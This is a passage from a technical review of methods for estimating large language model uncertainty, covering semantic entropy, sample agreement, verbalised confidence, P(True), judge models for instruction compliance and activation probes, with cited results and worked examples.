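$$p(c|x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s|x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c|x)\log p(c|x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three different answers. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Combining the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

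A program has to estimate this from a limited number of samples. The estimator in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages $-\log p(c|x)$ over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.20 nats in the same example. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) weight each group by its normalised probability, in line with the definition. They also introduced a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities, and it performed about as well.

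Suppose a model answers "Paris" four times and "Lyon" once. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

This number is calculated for the prompt as a whole, so the "Lyon" response has the same uncertainty as the four that name Paris. Each answer's share of the samples gives a confidence for each response, 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon.

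The samples must vary enough to reveal doubt but stay close to what the model would normally write. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found the method fairly insensitive to how they sampled. Grouping the samples can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, some samples gave only the year 1998 and others gave the exact date. The program put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers were consistent.

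### How well agreement predicts correctness

With ten samples per question, the largest model Kuhn and colleagues tested gave answers with an average of 1.89 distinct meanings on trivia questions it answered correctly and 3.89 on those it got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the distinct meanings gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66.

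Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on 30 combinations of models and datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may well change if the model is sampled again. In one of their examples, a model sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar wrong one. They state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

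A model can also judge groups of its own answers. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) turns each group into an option in a multiple-choice question, adds "None of the above", and uses the probability the model gives an option as its confidence. Across seven models, AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 on trivia questions and from 0.82 to 0.85 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Without the sampled alternatives, the method reduces to P(True), and AUROC on the search questions fell to between 0.61 and 0.80. Without grouping, it was between 0.74 and 0.79. Sampling and grouping therefore both improved AUROC, at least for short factual answers.

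Other recent results for plain agreement are weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was positive in all twelve settings but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement of the models tested, at 0.89, but the lowest correlation, at 0.20.

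Agreement between samples varies little from question to question when a model is strong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question on an American law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of 77 questions. The strongest models made few errors and repeated each one in all five samples, so voting could not correct them. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by about four to five percentage points.

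*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) likewise reports that errors that vary between samples become much rarer in larger models, while errors that repeat stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method in the study had trouble with repeated errors. As models improve, checking for agreement between samples will therefore probably miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

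Taking more samples cannot correct a model that favors a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A majority vote is right about 32% of the time with five samples and about 15% of the time with 25. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which voting first improved and then declined as the number of samples grew, and it warns that correlated samples can produce "a confident shared error".

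*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines why wrong samples agree by comparing their agreement with what would occur if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. If a model is right with probability $p$ and there are $C$ options, each wrong option would have probability $(1-p)/(C-1)$, which is 0.1 for $p=0.7$ and four options. In the open-weight models, a stable preference for a particular answer to each question explained nearly all of the agreement among wrong samples, but it explained less in a family of frontier models.

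Reasoning before answering may add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, which avoids other differences between reasoning and ordinary models. It reports that reasoning makes wrong samples more likely to match. In one model with 8 billion parameters, a higher log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on. The paper does not claim that the increase in matching errors measurably reduces the benefit of voting at the scale it tested.

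### When different responses all comply

These methods have a more basic problem when applied to instructions, because responses can differ in meaning without any of them being wrong. In an example from Heo and colleagues, "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" both follow the instruction. Neither sentence entails the other, so semantic entropy treats them as conflicting answers.

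Suppose a user asks for one sentence about exercise that contains no commas. The model is sampled five times, and each response mentions a different topic: muscles, stress, sleep, bones or mood. None contains a comma. Because the five responses differ in meaning, each forms its own group with a share of 0.2, and the semantic entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples. A threshold that accepts the Paris question, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats, could reject this prompt even though every response follows the instruction.

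Grouping by meaning can also hide violations of instructions. Suppose the user asks for the name of France's capital in lower case, and the model writes "paris" three times and "Paris" twice. All five answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0, but two of them break the instruction. Many constraints concern only form, which the entailment tests are meant to ignore.

SelfCheckGPT's comparisons have the same difficulty, since samples about stress or sleep don't support a sentence about muscles. The similarity scores that Xiao and colleagues recommend could even reverse the ranking. If a user bans punctuation and four of five samples use it anyway, the one that complies will probably look least like the others and get the lowest confidence.

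Farquhar and colleagues met a related problem when they resampled sentences from biographies. The new version might describe a person's profession where the original had described the family, so a difference did not imply doubt about any fact. They split the text into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true. For an instruction, the equivalent step is to check whether each sample meets the constraint and group the samples by the result.

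### Grouping by compliance

With this grouping there are at most two groups, and the meaning of the text no longer matters. The five sentences about exercise all go into one group, so their entropy is 0. But entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, and it is the same if all five samples break the instruction:

| Five samples | Grouped by | Sizes of groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
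| Four "Paris", one "Lyon" | Meaning | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| Five different sentences, all compliant | Meaning | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| Five different sentences, all compliant | Compliance | 5 | 0 |
| Three comply, two violate | Compliance | 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| All five violate | Compliance | 5 | 0 |

Entropy measures whether the model behaves consistently. For a factual question, grouping the answers does not show which one is correct, so people can only hope that consistent answers are right. For compliance, the program must label each sample as a pass or a violation before grouping them, and entropy then discards those labels. The share of passes uses the labels, and is 1 for five passes and 0 for five violations.

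Consistent violations are realistic. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, four models obeyed a ban on punctuation only 10% to 24% of the time. If a model had an independent 10% chance of obeying in each sample, all five samples would break the ban for about 59% of prompts, and the entropy for those prompts would be 0.

### The disagreement over instructions

Heo and colleagues say that methods based on several samples are "less applicable to instruction-following tasks", because the task is to obey the instruction, whatever the response means. They did not test this claim. None of the six methods in their first experiment uses repeated samples, and their models generated only one response to each instruction, by greedy decoding.

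Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report a result that seems to contradict these findings. They sampled five responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 handcrafted instructions, such as "write a sentence about the weather without digits". Their uncertainty score is the entropy of the extracted answers. For an instruction, the "answer" is whether a rule-based checker passes the response.

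The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.963 on the instructions, compared with 0.680 on the mathematics problems and 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions. Arana and colleagues think the difference arises because compliance is binary, which makes variation a direct sign of risk.

The two positions are compatible, because Heo and colleagues object to grouping responses by meaning, while Arana and colleagues group them by compliance. Even the "semantic entropy" in Arana and colleagues' comparison sorts responses by whether they satisfy the instructions. Neither study tested ordinary semantic entropy on constraints.

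The figure of 0.963 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the checker's five results determine both the uncertainty score and the label that the score is supposed to predict. The study takes a majority vote over the five samples, so a prompt counts as an error when at least three of them break the constraint. A prompt with three passes and a prompt with two both have an entropy of 0.67 nats, but only the one with two passes counts as an error.

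How well such a score ranks prompts depends on how often the models fail a prompt in every sample. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of complying in each sample on half of the prompts, and a 10% chance on the other half. Any given number of passes would be as common among the easy prompts as the same number of failures among the hard ones. Entropy would therefore have the same distribution for successes and errors, and AUROC would be 0.5.

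The models in this study almost never failed a constraint in every sample. GPT-4o met all 30 constraints by majority vote, and the other three models each failed 10. If the AUROC pools the four models, it therefore covers 30 errors and 90 successes. An error with an entropy of 0 can at best tie with a success, for half credit. With $u$ such errors, AUROC cannot exceed $1-u/60$, so an AUROC of 0.963 allows at most two. In at least 28 of the 30 errors, the model complied in some samples and not in others.

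In each of those cases, at least one of the five samples had passed, so a user with the checker could have returned that sample without computing entropy. Arana and colleagues did not test constraints that need a judge model. A judge that makes the same mistake on every sample would create false agreement.

In their results for all three tasks together, the five samples agreed completely in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and 40 of those unanimous answers (9.5%) were wrong. In the other 99 combinations, the majority answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Disagreement is therefore a strong warning in this data, but about 40% of all errors occurred when the samples agreed. At most two of the 40 unanimous errors can have come from the instruction-following task, so at least 38 came from mathematics and multiple choice. This method therefore missed more than half of the 71 errors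 the models made on those two tasks.

### The cost of sampling

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed to write a response. The paper that introduced self-consistency suggests 5 or 10 samples, Farquhar and colleagues used ten for most of their tests, and SelfCheckGPT used 20. A ten-sample estimate for a 500-word reply requires generating about 5,000 words, most of which the user never sees.

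Comparing the answers adds to the computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each tested in both directions, although Kuhn and colleagues reduce the number by comparing a new answer with only one member of each group. Their inference model is also much smaller than the model that writes the answers, so sampling still takes most of the computation. Asking a language model about every sentence takes more computation. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT test had about eight sentences each, so checking one passage against 20 samples takes about 160 questions.

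Cao and colleagues found that their multiple-choice method needed only two extra samples to compete with methods that used up to sixteen. But it requires access to token probabilities, and they tested it on question answering and summarisation.

Arana and colleagues used their score to save computation by prompting the model again, with a request to reason step by step, only where the samples disagreed enough. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, and the method used 22.5% fewer tokens than prompting again in every case. But always prompting again does not require an uncertainty score, and without the five samples it might use fewer tokens than their method. It also reached a reported accuracy of 100%, or no errors in 520 cases, which is surprising when no model had scored above 82% on the multiple-choice questions.

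When a checker can test whether a draft meets a constraint, retrying is a better use of computation than sampling repeatedly to estimate uncertainty. If each draft has an independent 60% chance of complying, a system that retries until one passes needs 1.7 drafts on average, whereas an entropy estimate from five samples always requires five.

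## Asking the model how confident it is

Asking the model how likely its response is to be right takes less computation than repeated sampling. The reply, known as verbalised confidence, adds only a few tokens, and any service that returns text can provide it. But the reply is itself generated text, so a model may write "95%" because such numbers often follow confident prose in its training data, regardless of how often it is right.

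### Forms of the question

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic problems. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), a method based on asking models whether a proposed answer is true or false. Two papers from 2023 used only prompting. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and for confidence in words. Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, had models reason before giving an answer and a numerical confidence, and found that the numbers were poorly calibrated and that models were often confident when wrong. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, mention that human annotators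 tend to prefer text with fewer signs of doubt, which may explain this overconfidence.

A model that gives one answer and one confidence score can report 90% without considering any other answer. Listing several guesses makes it compare them. A later version of this method, the verbalised probability distribution, adds the option "None of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give an example in which a model assigns 0.62 to Paris, 0.18 to London, 0.05 to Berlin and 0.15 to "None of the above". To raise Paris to 0.95, the model would have to lower the total probability of the other options.

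Hedging words such as "probably" and "might" also express confidence, but a program has to turn them into numbers before it can rank responses. It can look up each phrase in a fixed table, or a judge model can read the whole response and score how certain it sounds.

### P(True) and its missing probability

For P(True), the model reads a question and a proposed answer, followed by two options: (A) the answer is true, or (B) it is false. The method measures confidence as the probability that the next token is A, rather than using the model's written reply, so it needs access to token probabilities.

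Suppose the probability of A is 0.30 and the probability of B is 0.10. The raw P(True) is 0.30, which looks like doubt, although the model favours "true" by three to one. The normalised form compares only the two options:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(\text{True})=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}=\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.10}=0.75$$

The missing 0.60 is spread over the other tokens that could begin the reply, such as "The", "Yes", an opening bracket, or A with a space before it, which many models treat as a separate token. Some of these would lead to the same verdict in another form. The chance of a "true" verdict would be 0.90 if all of them led to "true" and 0.30 if none did. Normalising assumes that the missing probability splits three to one between "true" and "false", as it does between A and B, which may not be true. Normalising also gives 0.75 when the two probabilities are 0.003 and 0.001, although the model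 is then very unlikely to reply with either letter.

Normalising can also change the ranking of responses. If a second response gets 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B, it ranks above the first by the raw value (0.50 against 0.30) and below it by the normalised value (0.56 against 0.75). The two forms can therefore have different AUROCs on the same data. The raw value combines doubt about the answer with the chance that the model fails to follow the instruction to reply with a letter.

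How well P(True) performs seems to depend heavily on the model. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.698, but Hager and colleagues measured only 0.471 to 0.550 on multiple-choice questions with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B.

### Hedging words and stated numbers

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three measures of confidence in 80 models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from mathematics to law. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and hedging words if the model was uncertain. The three measures were the stated score, the normalised token probability of the whole response, and how certain the wording sounded. For the third, the team removed the score and had another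 model, Llama 4 Maverick, judge the text.

Averaged over all the models, hedging was best on both AUROC and ECE, by roughly 10%. The results for individual models are less clear. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.263 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
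| GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Grok-3-beta | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.846 | 0.776 | not available | 0.741 |

Hedging has a large advantage in the weak models and little or none in the strong ones. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often didn't follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to score such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. Part of the high AUROC therefore comes from the judge scoring failures to follow instructions as uncertainty. The judge also saw the question and the explanation, and it was a much better model than the smallest ones tested, so it may have scored some wrong answers as uncertain because it detected the errors.

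Hedging did not always have the best calibration either. For GPT-4.1, token probability had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.166 for hedging and 0.176 for the stated number. The study also dropped an average of 17% of responses because a program could not extract the answer or a confidence value. Poor instruction following caused many of these failures, so the scores exclude many cases where a model broke the instructions.

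In the Qwen3 family, the models with post-training, which included preference tuning, were better calibrated (lower ECE) than the original models and had higher AUROC. This held for all three kinds of confidence, including token probability.

Wang and Zhang reached a different verdict on hedging a year later. They compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. For open-ended questions, they took 500 each from three sets: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and conversations about a passage. Another model, GPT-5.1, decided whether the answers were correct. They tested each verbal form on a single response and also averaged the confidence over groups of matching answers from five samples:

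| Form | AUROC, one response | ECE, one response | AUROC, five samples | ECE, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number after reasoning | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Full distribution | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.790 | 0.146 |

Hedging was the weakest form on every average. But the two studies used different procedures. Wang and Zhang converted expressions to numbers with a fixed mapping, while the judge in the earlier study read each response in context. Wang and Zhang also tested only four models and left out very weak ones such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, where hedging had its largest lead. The value of hedging seems to depend on who or what interprets it.

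The full distribution needed only one response, and its average AUROC was slightly above the 0.761 that semantic entropy reached with five samples. It also reduced overconfidence on hard questions. On the questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-4B was right about a quarter of the time, and its ECE was 0.643 when it gave a number after reasoning and 0.198 when it gave a full distribution.

Taking five samples improved the averages for every form, but it could hurt calibration when a model was usually right. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the conversational questions correctly, and sampling raised the ECE of its stated number from 0.010 to 0.108. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray answers lowered a confidence that had been close to the model's actual accuracy.

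A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured this separately from stated confidence in 14 models, using questions about topics such as invented entities and events after a model's training. How well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy was not reliably related to how often it declined, although 14 models are too few to be sure. When the task is to follow a constraint, declining can also distort the label. If the instruction is to avoid commas, a refusal without commas passes the check although the model has not done the task.

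### Training a model to state its confidence

Hager and colleagues' uncertainty distillation trains a model to state a confidence that would otherwise require many samples. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each question in a calibration set many times. A program groups equivalent answers and records each answer's share of the samples.
2. A regression compares these shares with the correct answers and converts them into probabilities. It can stretch or shrink the scale but never reverses the order.
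3. A program turns each probability into one of five labels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and appends it to the answer. The model then trains on its own labelled answers.

Suppose a model chooses option C in 80 of 100 samples, but answers chosen about that often are right only 55% of the time. The regression changes 0.80 to 0.55. With five equal bins, 0.55 falls in the middle one, so the training example pairs option C with "medium confidence". After training, the model gives an answer and a confidence label in a single response.

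The team used 20,000 calibration questions and 100 samples per question for each of two multiple-choice datasets. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and SocialIQA asks about social situations. The method had the highest AUROC in all four combinations of model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | Plain prompting | Semantic clustering, 20 samples | Uncertainty distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
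| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

Before training, the confidence labels were a poor guide to accuracy. When prompted on SocialIQA, Llama was right 68.4% of the time in its lowest confidence group and 65.1% in its highest. Converting to probabilities also mattered, as AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.680 without it.

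The comparison probably favours the trained labels somewhat, because the team sorted the other methods' continuous scores into five bins, which creates ties that can lower AUROC. Distillation also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, to 53.2% from 61.3% with plain prompting. In a smaller model, training on more wrong answers with low-confidence labels raised AUROC but reduced accuracy. When a model had already seen the calibration questions in training, calibrated token probabilities worked slightly better than distillation.

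The method could in principle be adapted to constraints. A checker would sort the samples into passes and violations, and the share of samples in each group would replace the share for each answer. But while the word "Paris" is enough for a trained model to identify which group its answer belongs to, a word limit would require it to count the words in its response. Without counting, it could learn only how hard a prompt usually is, and would give the same label to a response that met the limit and one that broke it. Hager and colleagues tested only question answering, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

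### From truth to compliance

When the task is following instructions, the question "Is this answer true?" becomes "Does this response meet this constraint?" Heo and colleagues included a stated number and both forms of P(True) among the methods they tested on instructions. The prompt changes only slightly, but the model needs a different skill to answer it. To judge whether John Gamgee built the first artificial ice rink, a model must recall a fact, and rereading its own answer gives it no new evidence. But it must inspect the text to judge whether a response has fewer than 200 words, and the text contains all the evidence it needs.

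A language model can't always easily check whether its response follows an instruction. It receives text as tokens, so a word such as "tree" may arrive as a single unit that doesn't show its letters. To find a forbidden "e", the model must have learned how the word is spelled. To check a word limit, it must keep an accurate count over the whole response. If its count is usually within 10% of the truth, it can be confident that a 150-word response is under a limit of 200, but its confidence should be close to 50% for a response of 198 words. A model that reports 95% in both cases has not adjusted its confidence to its ability to count.

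The other forms of the question adapt less well to instruction following. Listing guesses with probabilities that sum to 1 makes sense when only one answer can be right. But two drafts can each have a 90% chance of meeting a constraint, and forcing those probabilities to sum to 1 would reduce each to 50%. The model has to divide the probability between "meets the constraint" and "breaks it" for each draft, which is equivalent to giving a single number.

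A more basic problem with hedging is that words like "probably" usually express doubt about a response's content, rather than about whether it follows the instructions. If a user asks for a poem without commas and the model includes one, the poem won't contain a hedge about the comma. Instructions can also affect how much a response hedges. If a user asks for a bold advertising slogan, leaving out "might" and "perhaps" fits the requested tone, but it doesn't show whether the slogan meets a word limit.

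Asking for confidence in the same response can cause the model to violate an instruction. If the response must end with a fixed phrase, a confidence value after that phrase breaks that rule, and "Confidence: 90%" breaks a rule that the reply must be in lower case. A program can remove the value before checking the response, or ask for it in a separate turn once the response is complete. The separate turn also lets the model assess the finished text. Confidence stated before the work begins, as in some tests of agents, can only be a forecast.

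### How well models judge single constraints

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this inspection, using 141 instructions with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote a response to each instruction, and people labelled every constraint "yes" if the response met it, "partial" if the response met only part of it, and "no" if it didn't. The judge models then had to give the same labels.

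One instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." These are two grammatical sentences, but "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e".

Lee and colleagues measured both accuracy over all constraints and macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. This matters because 555 of the 653 constraints (85%) have the label "yes".

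They also measured two kinds of inconsistency. Intrinsic inconsistency is the share of constraints for which a judge gives different labels when asked the same thing five times, with random sampling. Procedural inconsistency is the share of labels that change when the team alters the form of the task without altering the right answer, and here the judge's sampling is switched off. For example, they reordered the constraints in the prompt or paraphrased the response. The table shows some of the judges, with a simple rule added for comparison:

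| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Intrinsic inconsistency | Procedural inconsistency, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | n/a | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
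| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | n/a | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |

A rule that always answers "yes" would be as accurate as the best judges and perfectly consistent, but it would never find a violation. The judges did find some violations, as their macro-F1 scores show, but they also rejected constraints that the response had met. They were best at recognising "yes", worse at "no", and much worse at "partial". When a response only partly met a constraint, the judges answered "yes" more often than "partial".

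Reasoning before the verdict improved macro-F1 in all four models the team tested with and without it, but made repeated verdicts less consistent in three of them. Changes to the response had a smaller effect, altering 3.6% to 7.5% of labels.

The two inconsistency columns are not directly comparable, because a single different label in five runs counts as intrinsic inconsistency. Lee and colleagues also report how often pairs of runs disagree, which is more comparable to the figure for prompt changes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, pairs of runs disagreed 2.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for changes to the prompt. Asking this judge the same question repeatedly would therefore miss much of its instability.

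### When the model judges its own response

None of the judges in this test graded its own writing, so the results apply only partly to verbalised confidence. Inspection is still difficult, because a model that misses an "e" in someone else's sentence has no obvious advantage in finding one in its own. The judges' tendency to pass text that only partly meets a constraint probably carries over too, and would make a model overconfident about its own compliance.

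A weak judge adds little information when most responses comply. Suppose 85% of responses meet a constraint, and the model approves 95% of these but also 60% of the violations. Then 90% of the approved responses comply, only five percentage points more than among all responses. The AUROC of these yes-or-no verdicts is 0.675.

The accuracy figures do not carry over directly. Lee and colleagues chose a small model to write the responses because its mix of successes and failures was more informative. A stronger model would break fewer constraints, and its remaining violations might be harder to spot. The benchmark also uses fixed labels, so it doesn't measure calibration or show whether a judge would give violations a lower probability than successes. A judge can approve two responses and still be less sure of the one that breaks the constraint. The benchmark provides little evidence about letters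 and counting in particular, because only 25 constraints concern specific words or symbols and 76 concern numbers.

A model that judges its own response may also make errors that a separate judge would avoid. If it wrote 210 words because it lost count at 190, it may lose count in the same way when it checks. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges tend to give higher scores to text to which they assign a higher probability, and a model usually assigns a high probability to its own output. They suggest this may have affected the result for Qwen3.5-4B, which comes from the same family as the model that wrote the responses. To measure the size of this effect for constraints, the same models would have to judge both their own responses and those of other models.

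## Reading uncertainty from internal states

A model's stated confidence may leave out information that the model computed while reading the prompt or writing the response. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict success directly from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Activations at any layer can carry information about the prompt and the response that is missing from the token probabilities, which the model computes only at the end.

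### Building a probe

To build a probe for compliance, a researcher runs a model on several hundred prompts and records the activations at one layer and one token. The model writes a response to each prompt, and a checker labels it 1 for success or 0 for failure. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to most of the examples and tests it on the rest. With $h$ as the vector of activations, a logistic probe gives the confidence

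$$c=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction, and confidence rises as the activations move along it. Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. Activations of (1, 0.5) give a sum of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, while (0.2, 0.9) gives −1 and 0.27.

Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise a penalty over $N$ labelled examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a common form:

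$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is a proper scoring rule, so it favours calibrated confidence on examples like those in the training set. The second discourages large weights, which matters because real activations have thousands of dimensions. With 2,560 numbers per example and only 444 examples, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones, so only accuracy on held-out examples is informative.

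The choice of token limits what a probe can detect. At the last token of the prompt, the model has written nothing, so every response to that prompt gets the same score. If three of five samples meet a word limit, the best this probe can do is report 0.6 for all five. At the last token of the response, the activations can also reflect what the model wrote. *LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, reports that activations there encode the response's total length from the second layer onwards. To detect whether the response meets a word limit, a probe would still have to compare this length with the number in the prompt.

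A probe needs labelled examples and access to activations, which in practice requires a model with open weights. Once trained, it adds almost no computation.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, set out the general supervised approach for tasks such as question answering and translation. They train a function $g$ to predict a response's score from the prompt $x$ and the response $y$:

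$$g(x,y)\approx\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(y,y_{\text{true}})\mid x,y\bigr]$$

Here $s$ scores the response against a true answer, from 0 to 1. The inputs to $g$ are activations, token probabilities and entropies. If the model that wrote the response is closed, a second, open model can process the prompt and response to supply the activations. This lets Liu and colleagues score closed models, but the activations then do not measure the internal state of the model that wrote the response.

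Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that training on a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform their baseline methods. Good performance required training through the model's own features, by adjusting a small number of added weights, rather than only fitting a classifier on top. They also found that many models could estimate the uncertainty of other models' answers, so some of the useful information must concern the question or the answer rather than one model's private state.

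### Predicting success before writing begins

A probe at the last prompt token could predict a failure before the model uses any computation to generate a response. Di Cicco (2026) tested this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which checks solutions by running them. The model solved 40% of them on its first attempt.

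Di Cicco compressed the activations to fewer dimensions, fitted a logistic probe, and repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the problems. In each split, he chose the layer using only the training portion, since choosing the one with the best test score would inflate the result. The average AUROC was 0.881.

Longer problems may be harder, so he also predicted success from prompt length alone, which scored 0.657. He then fitted a regression that predicts each activation from prompt length, and subtracted its predictions. A probe on what remained scored 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But the problems also come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that recognised the tier from the topic or vocabulary would score well too.

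A stronger test comes from Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, who included a classifier based on word frequencies. It sees the prompt's words but none of the model's activations. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Model and task | Success rate | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.724 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
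| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.525 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning, mathematics | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning, mathematics | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Success means a correct greedy answer in the first two rows. For GPT-OSS it means a correct majority vote over five samples, and for programming it means at least one correct solution in five. In mathematics the probe usually has a clear lead, although length alone beats it for one model. In programming the words of the problem predict success nearly as well as the activations do, or slightly better. Di Cicco's length baseline was therefore probably too easy to beat.

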